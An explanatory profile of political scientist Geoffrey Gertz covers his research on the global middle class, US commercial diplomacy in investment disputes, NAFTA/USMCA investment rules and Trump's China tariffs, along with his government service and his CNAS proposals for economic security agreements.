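# Geoffrey Gertz: career and work in trade, economic security and AI policy

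## Education and early career, to 2016

Geoffrey Gertz is a political scientist who works on international business and foreign policy. He is a senior fellow in the Energy, Economics, and Security Program of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. According to his CNAS staff profile, *Geoffrey Gertz*, he studies digital policy, economic tools for protecting critical technologies, and geoeconomic competition, in which states compete through means such as tariffs, subsidies and sanctions. Much of this falls under economic security, the aim of keeping trade, investment and technology flows from creating risks to national security. One of its tools is export controls, which forbid companies to sell certain goods or technology abroad, such as advanced AI chips, or require a licence for the sale.

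Most dates in the table below come from his CV, the Brookings Institution's *Geoffrey Thomas Gertz*, which runs to 2020. The last comes from CNAS's (2024) announcement of his appointment. CNAS lists his two government posts without dates. In April 2022, the State Department announced the opening of the bureau where he worked, according to Politico Pro's *The State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy*, so he cannot have joined it under that name much before then.

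| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 2007 | BA in economics, DePauw University |
| 2007–08 | Junior fellow, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace |
| 2008–11 | Research analyst, Brookings Institution |
| 2012–13 | Speechwriter to the president, World Bank Group |
| 2013 | MPhil in international relations, University of Oxford |
| 2014–15 | Pre-doctoral research fellow, Brookings Institution |
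| 2015 to (end date not public) | Research associate, Global Economic Governance Programme, Oxford |
| 2016 | DPhil in international relations, University of Oxford |
| 2016–18 | Post-doctoral fellow, Brookings Institution |
| 2018 to (end date not public) | Fellow, Brookings Institution |
| Dates not public | Senior advisor, Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, State Department |
| Dates not public | Director for international economics, White House |
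| April 2024 to present | Senior fellow, CNAS |

Gertz began his career as an economist. After college at DePauw in Indiana, he spent a year at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, and three years at Brookings researching poverty, emerging economies and global economic governance. At the World Bank he wrote for Jim Yong Kim, then its new president, and was lead author of Kim's first plenary speech to the annual meetings of the Bank and the International Monetary Fund in October 2012. His CV gives only the year he received each degree, so it is unclear how the timing of this job related to his MPhil studies.

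### The global middle class

Gertz's best-documented work from his first period at Brookings is a book chapter with the economist Homi Kharas. Americans had cut their spending after the financial crisis, and Kharas and Gertz (2010) asked in *The New Global Middle Class* who could replace them as the world's main consumers. They concluded that Asian consumers could do so sooner than most analysts expected.

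They counted people as middle class if their household spent between $10 and $100 per person per day, adjusted for price differences between countries. The lower limit is roughly the poverty line in Portugal and Italy, and the upper limit is twice the median income in Luxembourg. To estimate how many people fell between these limits in 145 countries, they combined household surveys, which show the distribution of income, with national accounts, which show total household consumption.

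To extend the count to 2030, Kharas and Gertz projected economic growth with a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which output depends on capital, labour and productivity. They assumed that productivity in the United States would keep rising at 1.3 percent a year, its long-run average, and that poorer countries would catch up by adopting existing technology, with those furthest behind catching up fastest. Applied to every country, this rule would make the poorest African economies grow fastest, which they did not find credible. So among developing and transition economies, they allowed catch-up only for 28, including China, that had already sustained growth of 3.5 percent per person a year.

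| Middle class, millions (share of world total) | 2009 | 2020 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia Pacific | 525 (28%) | 1,740 (54%) | 3,228 (66%) |
| Europe | 664 (36%) | 703 (22%) | 680 (14%) |
| North America | 338 (18%) | 333 (10%) | 322 (7%) |
| World | 1,845 | 3,249 | 4,884 |

Asia's share of middle-class spending would rise from 23 to 59 percent over the same two decades. China, the seventh-largest market in 2009, would be the largest by 2020, and India would pass it by 2030.

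Kharas and Gertz called this a scenario, not a forecast, and they were least sure about China, where household consumption made up only 37 percent of output, against a world average of 61 percent. They compared China with two countries that had reached its stage earlier. Brazil had an income of about $7,600 per person in 1980 but a middle class of only 29 percent, and it barely grew for the next thirty years. South Korea reached a similar income in 1986 with a middle class of 53 percent and kept growing fast. China looked more like Brazil. Two countries are thin evidence that a large middle class causes later growth, since Brazil and Korea differed in much else. Their preferred remedy was to raise households' share of national income, for example by using the profits of state enterprises to cut taxes on labour. Raising consumption by ten percentage points of GDP would bring middle-class growth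 forward by three to four years.

The headcounts also depend heavily on where the floor is set. In 2009 about 26 percent of Chinese people lived on $5 to $10 a day, just below the floor, so a slightly lower one would have added hundreds of millions of people. The development economist Nancy Birdsall shows the same problem in Brazil, where one common definition puts the 2009 middle class at about 114 million people, another puts it at about 61 million, and only 36 million people meet both. The shift towards Asia depends much less on this choice than any single total does.

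In 2011, Gertz and Laurence Chandy wrote a policy brief and a *Washington Post* op-ed on falling world poverty, according to an earlier version of his Brookings CV. In 2015, he co-wrote a study of rural hunger with Kharas and others.

### Two routes out of an investment dispute

At Oxford, Gertz turned from studying growth in developing countries to studying the foreign companies that invest in them. An exporter can stop shipping to a country if its government turns hostile, but a company that has dug a mine there can't move it. The government has reason to offer good terms while it is trying to attract the company's money. Once the company has invested, it loses most of its bargaining power.

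Gertz's doctoral thesis, *Commercial Diplomacy and Investment Protection* (2016), treats each foreign investment as a bargain between the investor and the host state, partly written down and partly implied. An investment dispute begins when the host state breaks the bargain and ends when both sides accept a new one, with or without compensation. This definition applies regardless of who is to blame, so it includes cases where a government cancels a corrupt contract.

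Suppose an American company spends $300 million on a copper mine under a thirty-year licence. In the fifth year, when copper prices are high, the government revokes the licence. The company can try to negotiate alone, but the government may well break a new deal too. It can sue in the local courts, if it trusts the judges to rule against their own government. It also has two other options.

One is legal and starts with an investment treaty, in which states promise to treat each other's investors in certain ways, for example by paying compensation for expropriation. When Gertz wrote, there were about 3,000 such treaties between pairs of countries. Nearly all the recent ones also provide for investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS), in which a foreign investor brings an arbitration claim directly against the state where it invested.

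1. The company looks for the host state's consent to arbitration. It may find it in a treaty with the United States or in its own contract. Some companies invest through a subsidiary in a third country, often the Netherlands, because that country has a treaty with the host state.
2. It files a claim, for instance at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which is part of the World Bank Group. It needs no permission from Washington. The host state has consented in advance, and if it refuses to take part the case goes ahead without it.
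3. Three arbitrators decide whether revoking the licence broke the promises in the treaty or contract and, if so, how much the state owes.
4. The state pays, as states nearly always do. If it refuses, the company can go after the state's commercial property in most countries of the world. One investor with an award against Russia seized a Russian-owned apartment complex in Cologne worth $40 million.

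A company that wins usually gets money rather than its licence back, so this one has probably lost the mine for good. Gertz (2017), in *Commercial Diplomacy and Political Risk*, cites an average length of nearly five years for ICSID cases and average legal costs of $4.4 million for claimants.

The other route is through the American embassy. Commercial diplomacy means using a government's diplomats to help its companies abroad, including in disputes with foreign governments. The company's managers explain the case to the embassy's economic staff, and if the embassy takes it up, the ambassador raises it with the minister of mines. As Gertz describes it, the ambassador can then mediate or apply pressure. Mediation can help because the company has reason to exaggerate its losses and the government has reason to understate what it can pay. A diplomat who knows both sides can tell each what the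 other would really accept. The ambassador can apply pressure by bringing up the mine in meetings where the government wants something else from the United States, such as aid or trade. Open threats are rare. A former senior State Department official told Gertz that host governments often settled simply because they wanted to stay on good terms with Washington.

If this works, the company might get its licence back for a higher royalty, within months and with no public record. But the embassy does not have to help, and it may have more important business with that government. The company can also combine the routes. The ICSID convention bars a home state from giving "diplomatic protection" once a dispute is in arbitration, but it exempts informal exchanges aimed at a settlement. Business leaders told Gertz that arbitration was their last resort and that they would more likely go to the embassy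 first.

### The doctoral thesis

The people who built the arbitration system meant it to make it unnecessary for companies to seek their embassies' help. For much of the twentieth century the United States had pressed its companies' claims with aid cuts, trade sanctions and sometimes troops. In 1909 American marines supported a revolution in Nicaragua after its president threatened an American mining concession. Host states resented this pressure, and during the Cold War American officials disliked quarrelling over company assets with governments they wanted as allies. Aron Broches, the World Bank lawyer who designed ICSID, promised member countries in the early 1960s that it would "insulate such disputes from the realm of politics and diplomacy".

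In his thesis, for which he received his DPhil in 2016, Gertz examines whether that happened. He studies American diplomatic intervention since 1990 to protect American assets overseas, asking whether American diplomats still step into investment disputes now that companies can sue for themselves, and if so, why.

Gertz opens his thesis with a case from Côte d'Ivoire. In October 2003 a businessman arrived with 25 armed police officers and took over the offices of Cora de Comstar, a mobile phone company with two American investors. Within two weeks an American assistant secretary of commerce said publicly that the country could lose its trade preferences over the affair. American officials kept raising it through a civil war and a fragile peace process, until the Ivorian government paid the investors $6 million in May 2007 (the figure is $5 million elsewhere in the thesis). The investors had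 threatened to claim $54 million in arbitration. Gertz thinks they would have got far less without the US government's help, which is plausible but can't be established from a single case.

Gertz disagrees with earlier scholars about why the interventions continued. The political scientist Stephen Krasner and the economic historian Noel Maurer had reached opposite conclusions about how often the US government gave in to American companies, but both assumed that companies pressed for intervention and that the government would mostly rather stay out. If they were right, ISDS should end the interventions, because officials can tell a company to sue. Gertz argues that since the Cold War the government has had its own reasons to get involved. Diplomats wanted developing countries to respect contracts and property, and could use a live dispute as a concrete example. The State Department also had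 to justify its budget to Congress after the Soviet Union collapsed, and could point to its help for American business. Gertz made a similar argument the same year in an Oxford working paper, *Commercial Diplomacy and American Foreign Policy* (2016).

He used statistics on arbitration claims, a dataset of 256 disputes from leaked State Department cables, and seven case studies as evidence. He also drew on the first two for journal articles published in 2018. The case studies are the most direct test of motive because they compare companies that had political influence with companies that did not. In Ukraine in the 1990s, a group of small American firms got sustained help from officials as senior as Vice President Al Gore, though with modest results. Firestone, a large company with a long history in Liberia, got almost no help when the Liberian government reopened its rubber contract in 2006.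 American officials saw the renegotiation as part of cleaning up the country's finances and did not want to obstruct it.

That contrast is hard to explain by lobbying power alone. Other cases support Gertz's theory less clearly. When Venezuela seized the assets of American oil service companies in 2009, the embassy did nothing for them. Gertz counts this in favour of his theory because, he argues, Washington had given up on Venezuelan reform. But the embassy could not get meetings with Venezuelan officials, so it would have been kept out even if it had wanted to help. He also acknowledges that his choice of cases is biased towards long and difficult disputes, because those that diplomats settled quickly left few documents.

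The thesis covers only one home country, but Gertz mentions signs that others behave in the same way. In 2009, for example, Japan's prime minister, Taro Aso, phoned Hugo Chávez, and American diplomats believed the call had helped Toyota out of a dispute in Venezuela.

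## Brookings research on investment disputes, trade and China

After his doctorate, Gertz returned to Brookings to work in the Global Economy and Development program. He turned parts of his thesis into two peer-reviewed articles and worked on a book about how the State Department "learned to love" commercial diplomacy. The proposal reached the shortlist for the *Financial Times* and McKinsey's Bracken Bower prize in 2017, but the book was still in progress in 2020. After Donald Trump became president in January 2017, Gertz wrote more and more about trade policy for general readers.

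### When the ambassador is away

In the first article, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018, Gertz asks whether American companies benefit from their embassies' help. This is hard to measure because when an ambassador persuades a minister to settle a dispute, both the conversation and the dispute usually stay private. Gertz therefore counted arbitration claims, which are easier to observe. If ambassadors help companies settle quietly, more companies should file claims while an embassy has no ambassador.

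American ambassadors stay in a country for about two and a half years, and the next one arrives six months later on average. Gertz argues that these gaps have little to do with the host country. Political appointees leave when the presidency changes hands, and the Senate can be slow to confirm their successors. Even Australia once went 510 days without an American ambassador. Gertz compared the gaps with thirteen features of host countries and their relations with the United States, such as economic growth and American aid, and found no correlation stronger than 0.10. The vacancies are therefore somewhat like an experiment in which the embassy loses influence for reasons unrelated to any dispute.

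Gertz's data cover 112 treaty claims that American investors brought against developing countries between 2000 and 2013. He traced the owners of foreign subsidiaries to find the American companies behind them, which mattered because investors had filed 21 of the claims under treaties that the United States had not signed.

Investors filed 23 claims while the ambassador's post was vacant, a yearly rate of 0.074 per country, compared with 0.059 when an ambassador was in office. The rate was 26 percent higher, but that is only about five more claims than the lower rate would have produced, which could easily be chance. Gertz relies more on a regression with two parts. One part estimates which countries are unlikely to face any claims, for example because they have little American investment. The other predicts the number of claims for the rest, accounting for factors such as the investment climate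 and natural resources. For a country with an American investment treaty, the predicted number rises from 0.17 a year with an ambassador always in office to 0.34 when the post is empty for 90 percent of the year. The result is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, but only narrowly.

The effect of ambassadorial vacancies is concentrated in countries with weak rule of law, where officials decide cases individually and an ambassador can change the outcome. Vacancies have no effect where the rule of law is strong.

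Gertz advised caution because there are so few claims. The main result held in most of his checks but fell just short of statistical significance when he added American aid to the model. Venezuela, which faced 12 of the 112 claims, also complicates the result because its vacancy did reflect bad relations. Hugo Chávez refused to accept a new American ambassador in 2010. As an alternative explanation, Gertz could not rule out that governments treat American companies worse when no ambassador is there to object, though he knew of no evidence for this. He thought it less likely that ambassadors were talking companies out of suing, since Washington cannot block a claim and instructs its ambassadors to support investors. He concluded that politicians who hold up ambassadors' appointments for leverage at home should consider the cost to American business.

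### Do investment treaties keep diplomats out of disputes?

The second article, in *World Development*, tests Broches's promise for ICSID. The US Trade Representative's office was still repeating that promise in 2015, when it argued that arbitration can "resolve investment conflicts without creating state-to-state conflict". Small countries had the most to gain from this, because they are least able to resist pressure from Washington. Studies disagree about whether the treaties attract investment, but a country might reasonably sign one just to avoid that pressure.

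In *Legalization, Diplomacy, and Development* (2018), Gertz, Jandhyala and Poulsen carried out what they describe as the first test of this promise. They searched the State Department cables that WikiLeaks published in 2010 and 2011 and found 219 disputes between American investors and 73 developing countries since 1996. They counted an intervention as serious if American officials tied the dispute to aid, trade or other benefits, discussed it with the head of state, or raised it on an official visit.

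| Host country | Disputes | Share with serious US intervention |
|---|---|---|
| No investment treaty with the United States | 135 | 30% |
| Investment treaty with the United States | 84 | 29% |

A treaty made no clear difference in a regression either. For an otherwise average dispute that involved no contract and had not been through the local courts, the predicted chance of serious intervention was 12 percent without a treaty and 15 percent with one. Diplomats intervened more often when the investor had already gone to a local court or accused the state of breaking a contract. The investor's size and spending on lobbying had little independent effect, which supports the argument in Gertz's thesis that officials have their own reasons to intervene.

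Finding no difference may mean that there were too few disputes to detect one. Gertz and colleagues therefore calculated what size of effect was consistent with their data. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from a 7-percentage-point fall in the chance of serious intervention to a 16-point rise. They call even a 7-point fall negligible compared with the claims that treaties "insulate" disputes. That is a fair answer to those claims, since the data rule out an effect that large. But starting from 30 percent, a 7-point fall would still mean almost a quarter fewer interventions, a modest benefit that the data do not rule out.

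Three cases show how diplomats behaved in practice. In August 2004, the oil company Occidental asked the American embassy in Ecuador for help because the government was threatening to cancel its contract. By the end of the next day, the ambassador had raised the matter with the president and four ministers. Within weeks, Occidental told American officials that it would probably go to arbitration if it lost the contract, but the officials stayed involved. When Ecuador cancelled the contract in May 2006, the United States suspended trade talks with Ecuador the following day. Occidental later won $1.8 billion in arbitration, which an annulment panel reduced to $1 billion.

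In Guatemala, the small telecoms company Americatel got American officials to press its case against the national regulator, with little result. The government acted only when Americatel began the steps towards an arbitration claim, and Carlos Slim, the telecoms magnate whose company was on the other side of the dispute, bought out Americatel's business. The threat of arbitration seems to have given the diplomats more influence. Brazil has never ratified a treaty with ISDS, so American energy companies in dispute with its state oil company could not bring a treaty claim. The embassy did little for them because it was more interested in matters such as tax reform.

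Gertz and colleagues note that the leaked cables may not be typical of all cables, and that diplomats may not have reported disputes they quickly dismissed. Some investors in the no-treaty group could also have sued through a subsidiary in a third country, which would make the comparison less clear, though American investors brought more than four-fifths of their treaty claims under American treaties.

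Gertz and colleagues raise a stronger argument for the treaties, that the spread of arbitration may have made diplomacy gentler everywhere, including in countries that had signed no treaty with Washington. A comparison between countries with and without treaties could not detect this effect. Stephen Schwebel, a former president of the International Court of Justice, had called arbitration a "successful substitute for the gunboat diplomacy of the past", and American officials did make far fewer threats than during the Cold War. They tied a dispute to trade or other benefits in only 7 of the 219 cases. But outright expropriation had also become rarer, and countries had become less tolerant of such pressure, so arbitration may not explain the decline in threats.

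### Investment rules in NAFTA and its successor

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which Trump had promised to renegotiate, allowed investors from the United States, Canada and Mexico to bring ISDS claims. By early 2017 they had filed 59: 16 against the United States, 25 against Canada and 18 against Mexico. The United States had never lost a case. In *Renegotiating NAFTA*, Gertz (2017) compared four ways to change the ISDS system.

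| Option | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep ISDS, with minor updates | The three countries had already agreed a text in the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) | It would leave most complaints about ISDS unanswered |
| Drop enforceable protections | There was little evidence that they increased investment | Business would object, and Canada and Mexico might want protection from Trump |
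| Let only governments bring claims | Governments could stop controversial cases | Companies would depend on their governments |
| Join a permanent investment court | Judges would replace private arbitrators, and losers could appeal | Trump was unlikely to accept a new international court |

Gertz did not choose between the options, but he criticized the first most. The tobacco company Philip Morris had used ISDS to challenge health warnings and plain packaging, and the TPP's negotiators responded by letting governments exempt tobacco rules from such claims. Gertz thought this made no sense, because if ISDS threatened health rules, it did so in every industry, and if it didn't, tobacco needed no exemption. He cited his then-unpublished research on the cables to support the second option. If American diplomats intervened with or without a treaty, he argued, keeping them out of disputes was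 a poor reason to have one.

A year later, Gertz took a side in *Why Mexico should not fear losing NAFTA's investment rules*. The Trump administration wanted American companies to keep their right to sue Canada and Mexico, but did not want Canadian and Mexican companies to be able to sue the United States. Gertz called this incoherent and argued that if Washington insisted on opting out, Canada and Mexico should be ready to drop investor-state dispute settlement altogether. American investment in Mexico had more than tripled under NAFTA after adjusting for inflation, but he attributed this more to Mexican exports' easier access to the American market than to the investment rules.

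The successor agreement, the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), came into force in July 2020 and moved far in that direction. Canadian investors cannot bring ISDS claims under it and nobody can bring one against Canada, according to DLA Piper's *USMCA investor-state dispute settlement provisions* (2020). ISDS remains between the United States and Mexico in a reduced form. Companies in certain sectors that have a contract with the government have the widest rights, according to a trade-press report, *Panelists detail limited ISDS in USMCA*. Canada still has obligations to American investors under the agreement, but only governments can bring claims to enforce them. The negotiators chose something close to Gertz's third option for Canada and a much narrower version of the first for Mexico.

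Gertz had also foreseen one motive for the cuts to ISDS, asking in 2017 why Trump would want to make it more attractive for American carmakers to build factories in Mexico. The law firm Steptoe, in *USMCA Unlocked* (2019), attributes the cuts to the administration's view that ISDS encourages companies to move production abroad. The economists Hufbauer and Jung, in *An Unfortunate Casualty of the 'New NAFTA'* (2019), thought the cuts were a mistake and argued that ISDS served American interests. Gertz's evidence does not settle that question, because his argument that Mexico could do without ISDS is compatible with American investors being better off with it.

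In September 2018 Gertz said that even if the three governments reached a deal, it would face "huge obstacles", and that Democrats were unlikely to vote for what looked like a victory for Trump. But Congress later approved the deal, USMCA, with large majorities from both parties.

### Trump's tariffs on China

Gertz made that prediction in an interview with the Las Vegas Sun, *Expert* (2018), which was mostly about China. Trump had just announced tariffs on another $200 billion of Chinese imports (the newspaper printed "million"), and China had retaliated. Gertz agreed that the United States needed a new approach. For decades American governments had expected trade to make China more of a market economy, but the Chinese state was taking a larger role. He thought the strategy had stopped working, but not that it had been wrong to bring China into the world trading system.

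Supporters of the tariffs started from the same diagnosis. Years of talks had not stopped China from subsidising its companies or pressing foreign ones to hand over technology. China also sold far more to the United States than it bought, so supporters expected it to suffer more from a trade war and eventually give way. Gertz objected that Trump had no clear goal. Trump seemed to want a promise to buy more American farm products, which would leave the underlying conflict between the two economic systems unresolved. Gertz also thought Trump benefited politically from constant escalation and deal-making, whatever the outcome.

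Gertz also did not expect the tariffs to bring much manufacturing home soon. A television might contain parts from South Korea and Vietnam and undergo final assembly in China, and moving one stage out of such a chain is difficult. Production could shift to Vietnam over time, but Vietnam would still need good relations with China. Asked whether he preferred any other policy, Gertz said he did not. He wondered what "strategic disengagement" between the US and Chinese economies might look like, but had no plan for it.

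He also warned journalists against taking Trump's trade announcements at face value. When Trump imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium, for example, he at first exempted countries that supplied about 80 percent of American imports. Gertz's warning was useful for many of Trump's threats but a poor guide to the China tariffs, most of which stayed in place.

In 2019, Gertz returned to the question of aims in *Foreign Policy* with "Trump Can't Decide What He Wants from China". The "phase one" deal of January 2020 supported much of his complaint. China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels, but the deal left its industrial subsidies largely alone. Supporters could reply that China also promised better protection for intellectual property, and signed while most of the tariffs remained. Gertz wrote about the deal for East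 Asia Forum in March 2020, in "'Phase one' China trade deal tests the limits of US power". China later fell well short of the promised purchases, though it is hard to know how much it would have bought without the pandemic.

### Apps, export loans and state capitalism

Gertz saw more agreement in Washington on investment screening than on tariffs. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. In the 2018 interview, he gave the traditional example of a Chinese buyer acquiring a wind generator next to a military base. By then, officials had begun to worry about technology that might become strategically important in twenty years, and Congress had just strengthened the committee's powers.

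In 2019 Gertz wrote about two cases that extended the idea of national security further, to consumer apps. The Chinese gaming company Kunlun had bought Grindr, a gay dating app that held its users' locations, private messages and in some cases HIV status. CFIUS pressed Kunlun to sell it, and in April Gertz and the political scientist Sarah Bauerle Danzman explained the case on the *Washington Post*'s political science blog. That November, after news that CFIUS was examining the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok over its purchase of an earlier app, Musical.ly, Gertz wrote another explanation, headlined "Is TikTok a threat to national security?" The worry was that the Chinese government might obtain Americans' personal data and, with TikTok, influence what they saw.

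In *Geoeconomic Competition: Will State Capitalism Win?* (2020), Gertz and the political scientist Miles Evers start from the view that states increasingly compete through a closely connected world economy rather than on the battlefield, and that the line between economic and national security is disappearing. They ask whether this favours countries like China, where the state plays a large part in directing business.

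At Brookings, Gertz also worked on export credit, a field in which China's state lenders had already undermined the rules. Governments often lend to foreign buyers of their companies' goods, or guarantee such loans. If governments compete to offer the cheapest credit, they all end up subsidising the buyers. To prevent this, a group of mostly rich countries agreed limits on the terms they would offer, in an informal pact known as the Arrangement. China became the world's largest provider of export credit without joining it.

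In *Cascading noncompliance* (*Review of International Political Economy*, 2022), Bunte, Gertz and Zeitz ask why the Arrangement began to break down after limiting price competition for decades. They think China's rise helped to start the process but does not fully explain it. In a 2020 draft of the paper, they describe how an outside challenger can change the members' own incentives. For example, if a Chinese manufacturer won a railway contract with the help of a cheap state loan, Germany might break the limits to help its own manufacturer win the next one. France would then have a German competitor to match as well as a Chinese one.

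## Government service and the move to CNAS

Gertz left Brookings to work for the Biden administration, where he had jobs at the White House and the State Department. His published biographies don't give the date of the move or the dates and order of the two jobs. When CNAS later announced his appointment, it described the White House job first and added that he had "also" served at the State Department. Biographies usually start with the latest job, so he probably went to the White House second, but that is only a guess from the wording.

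### Digital policy at the State Department and the White House

At the State Department, Gertz was a senior advisor in the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, where he covered American diplomacy on digital regulation and cross-border data flows. Data crosses a border when, for example, a Brazilian company stores its customer records with an American cloud provider in Virginia. Some governments require companies to keep such records inside the country, to protect privacy or to help local providers. American cloud companies then lose business or have to build new data centres. The subject is close to the commercial diplomacy Gertz had studied, though a data rule affects a whole industry, while an investment dispute usually concerns one company.

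At the White House, Gertz was director for international economics, covering emerging technology and digital policy. A director is a staff official who handles one area of policy. Ivan Kanapathy, for example, was director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. According to the Federalist Society, Kanapathy advised the president and the national security advisor and led efforts to develop a common policy across agencies. He was also a deputy senior director, so his duties may have been wider than Gertz's.

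Directors rank below senior directors, who oversee a whole field. Peter Harrell was senior director for international economics from January 2021 through 2022, according to his U.S. Chamber of Commerce speaker biography, *Peter Harrell*. Without dates for Gertz's time there, it is unclear whether he worked under Harrell. A director's duties are also hard to determine from the title alone. An earlier director for international economics, Matthew Goodman, worked on the G-20 and other presidential summits, according to BritishAmerican Business' *Meet the Speaker*. Another, Chris Kennedy, started in March 2024 and covered climate and trade, critical minerals and digital trade, according to his CNAS profile, *Chris Kennedy*. It is unclear from the profile whether he took over any of this work from Gertz.

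Gertz held a joint appointment to the NSC and the National Economic Council (NEC), which coordinates economic policy. The two councils answer to different presidential advisers and approach the same problem differently. If the government is considering limits on sending Americans' data to China, for example, security officials will worry about spying, while economic officials will worry about the cost to American companies and about other governments copying the limits. Someone who works for both councils has to deal with both concerns before the question reaches the president.

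In October 2023, the US Trade Representative withdrew American support for proposed World Trade Organization rules that would have protected the free flow of data across borders. In February 2024, President Biden ordered limits on bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China and several other countries. Both decisions concerned subjects that Gertz worked on in government, but his biographies don't list a role in either, and he may have left before the second.

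### CNAS and *Derisky Business*

CNAS announced on 23 April 2024 that Gertz had joined its Energy, Economics, and Security Program. The program's director, Emily Kilcrease, has co-written much of his work since. She had also served on the NSC staff and at the Commerce Department, and had been deputy assistant US trade representative for investment.

In 2024 the two started a CNAS podcast, *Derisky Business*, which comes out about every two weeks. "Derisking" means reducing a country's dependence on a rival, usually China, without cutting off trade altogether. The first episode was about Biden's new tariffs on Chinese electric vehicles, batteries and solar panels. Later guests included Alan Estevez, then the Commerce Department's under secretary, and the European Union's ambassador to Washington.

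Amazon pays for part of the podcast, as CNAS discloses in the show's description. Amazon imports consumer goods, sells cloud computing and designs AI chips, so it has a commercial interest in several of the podcast's regular subjects. JPMorganChase supports CNAS financially. CNAS disclosed this in the notes to an August 2026 episode in which two of the bank's executives discussed their report on AI competition with China. CNAS says that it maintains "strict intellectual independence" from its supporters and has sole editorial control over its work. It also says that it takes no institutional positions, does not lobby, and names its donors on its website every year. Listeners can take the funding into account, but they can't tell from the disclosures whether it affects which topics and guests the hosts choose.

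### Economic security agreements

In the 2018 interview about Trump's China tariffs, Gertz had no alternative policy to offer. In *A World Safe for Prosperity* (*Foreign Affairs*, February 2025), he and Kilcrease proposed one, a new kind of trade deal called the economic security agreement. Partners would align their technology and investment controls and lower trade barriers between them in key sectors. CNAS's *Launch Economic Security Agreements*, a policy paper from January 2025, sets out the details.

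The proposal is based on two criticisms of the existing trade system. The system makes too little distinction between trading with an ally and trading with an adversary, and traditional trade deals leave out security tools such as export controls, so governments negotiate those separately, if at all.

Suppose the United States wants Japan to stop selling an advanced component to China. If Japan agrees, its manufacturers lose a large customer and get nothing in return, because tariffs are negotiated separately. Under an economic security agreement, Japan would adopt the export control and the United States would commit to lowering its barriers to the component. The Japanese manufacturers would recover some of their lost sales, while the United States would make the component harder for China to get and gain a more secure supplier. The agreement could also commit both countries to help each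 other if China used trade to punish one of them. The bargain would work less well for a component bought mostly by factories in China, because better access to the American market wouldn't make up for the lost sales.

The CNAS paper names the United Kingdom, Australia and Japan as the first candidates. Britain had wanted closer economic ties with the United States since Brexit, Australia has critical minerals and experience of Chinese trade pressure, and Japan is important in the chip industry and had long wanted a trade deal. The European Union would take longer because its member states and the European Commission share the relevant powers. The paper recommends holding regular talks with the Europeans in the meantime on a short list of issues, kept separate from tariff disputes.

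Congress would also have to help. Under trade promotion authority, it sets goals for trade negotiations and promises a fast vote on the result. The last such authority expired in 2021 and Biden did not ask for another, which limited his administration to what the CNAS paper calls "watered-down deals" that did not need congressional approval. The criticism came from a program that had recently hired a member of Biden's White House economic staff.

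### How an agreement might work in North America

The first good opportunity to try the idea was the USMCA, which its three members must review by July 2026. In *Economic Security in North America*, Kilcrease and Gertz (2025) recommended adding economic security commitments to the agreement and drafted treaty text that negotiators could use. They had submitted an earlier version to the Office of the US Trade Representative, which had expressed interest in aligning more closely with Canada and Mexico on economic security.

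| Area | What each country would do | What it would get from its partners |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment | Screen investments for security risks, with the power to block them or set conditions | Faster reviews for its own investors |
| Unfair competition from countries such as China | Consult on tariffs or quotas for products that any member nominates | Exemption from any measures the three agree |
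| Technology | Maintain export controls and keep untrusted suppliers out of sensitive networks | Faster licences for technology trade within North America |

The investment rules would require the most change from Mexico, which was only considering a screening system when Kilcrease and Gertz wrote. The American worry is that car-parts factories in Mexico could help Chinese companies get around the USMCA's rules of origin, which set how much of a car must come from North America to qualify for lower tariffs. Under the draft text, if a Chinese company planned to build such a factory, Mexico would have to be able to find out who ultimately owns the company, and to block the factory or set conditions for it. Mexico would also warn the United States and Canada that a decision was coming.

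Mexico would still make the decision, and the United States and Canada could not overturn it. Even if Mexico approved the factory, the Chinese company could not use its Mexican subsidiary to get a faster review when investing in Texas. Kilcrease and Gertz considered denying faster reviews to companies from every country outside the USMCA, which might have provoked China less. They decided against it because it would mean more paperwork for everyone, and a faster review doesn't oblige a government to approve anything.

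A new Economic Security Committee would oversee these commitments. It could settle disputes about whether a country had set up the institutions it promised, but could only arrange consultations about individual decisions. In the arbitration Gertz had studied, by contrast, an investor can challenge a government's decision before an outside tribunal. The committee's limited powers would make the commitments easier to accept but also weaker. The United States could complain if Mexico never opened a screening office, but would have little recourse if the office approved almost every Chinese factory.

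Kilcrease and Gertz wanted the three countries to impose tariffs earlier. Anti-dumping cases are slow, and duties often arrive after cheap imports have damaged an industry. Under their plan, a member could nominate a product, such as a type of steel, as soon as it had evidence of a specific threat. The three countries' tariffs could differ, as long as China couldn't exploit the differences. The revenue could go into a fund for things like port security, though the fund is the only recommendation that the American government could not carry out under existing law. They acknowledged that tariffs can raise costs for North American manufacturers that compete abroad, and suggested refunding the tariffs on parts that go into exports.

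Canada and Mexico have strong reasons to cooperate, since each sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States. After talking to people in both countries, Kilcrease and Gertz thought the two governments were willing to cooperate extensively, but they also saw reasons both might refuse.

One reason was that American promises had become much less credible. During the original USMCA talks, the United States gave Canada and Mexico written commitments about relief from future tariffs under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. The second Trump administration imposed Section 232 tariffs on them anyway. Kilcrease and Gertz suggested pausing these tariffs while the talks made progress, or exempting a few prominent products, but admitted that they had no complete remedy. The same problem affects economic security agreements in general. Trade promotion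 authority would reassure partners that Congress will vote on a deal, but Canada and Mexico faced new tariffs even though Congress had approved the USMCA by a large majority.

China was also likely to retaliate, and it controls much of the world's supply of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. CNAS's *Fortress North America* points out that Mexico is especially exposed because its factories depend heavily on Chinese inputs. Kilcrease and Gertz thought that requiring a joint response could backfire, so their text would only signal that the three countries intended to coordinate. That may do little to help a Mexican manufacturer that has lost its supplier. Kilcrease and Gertz expected the risk to fall only as the three countries depended less on China.

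Canada and Mexico also couldn't tell what Washington wanted from China. The administration sometimes pushed for derisking and at other times seemed open to relaxing its technology controls in return for better relations. A country that followed the first policy could face Chinese retaliation alone if Washington switched to the second. Gertz had already written in Trump's first term that Trump couldn't decide what he wanted from China.

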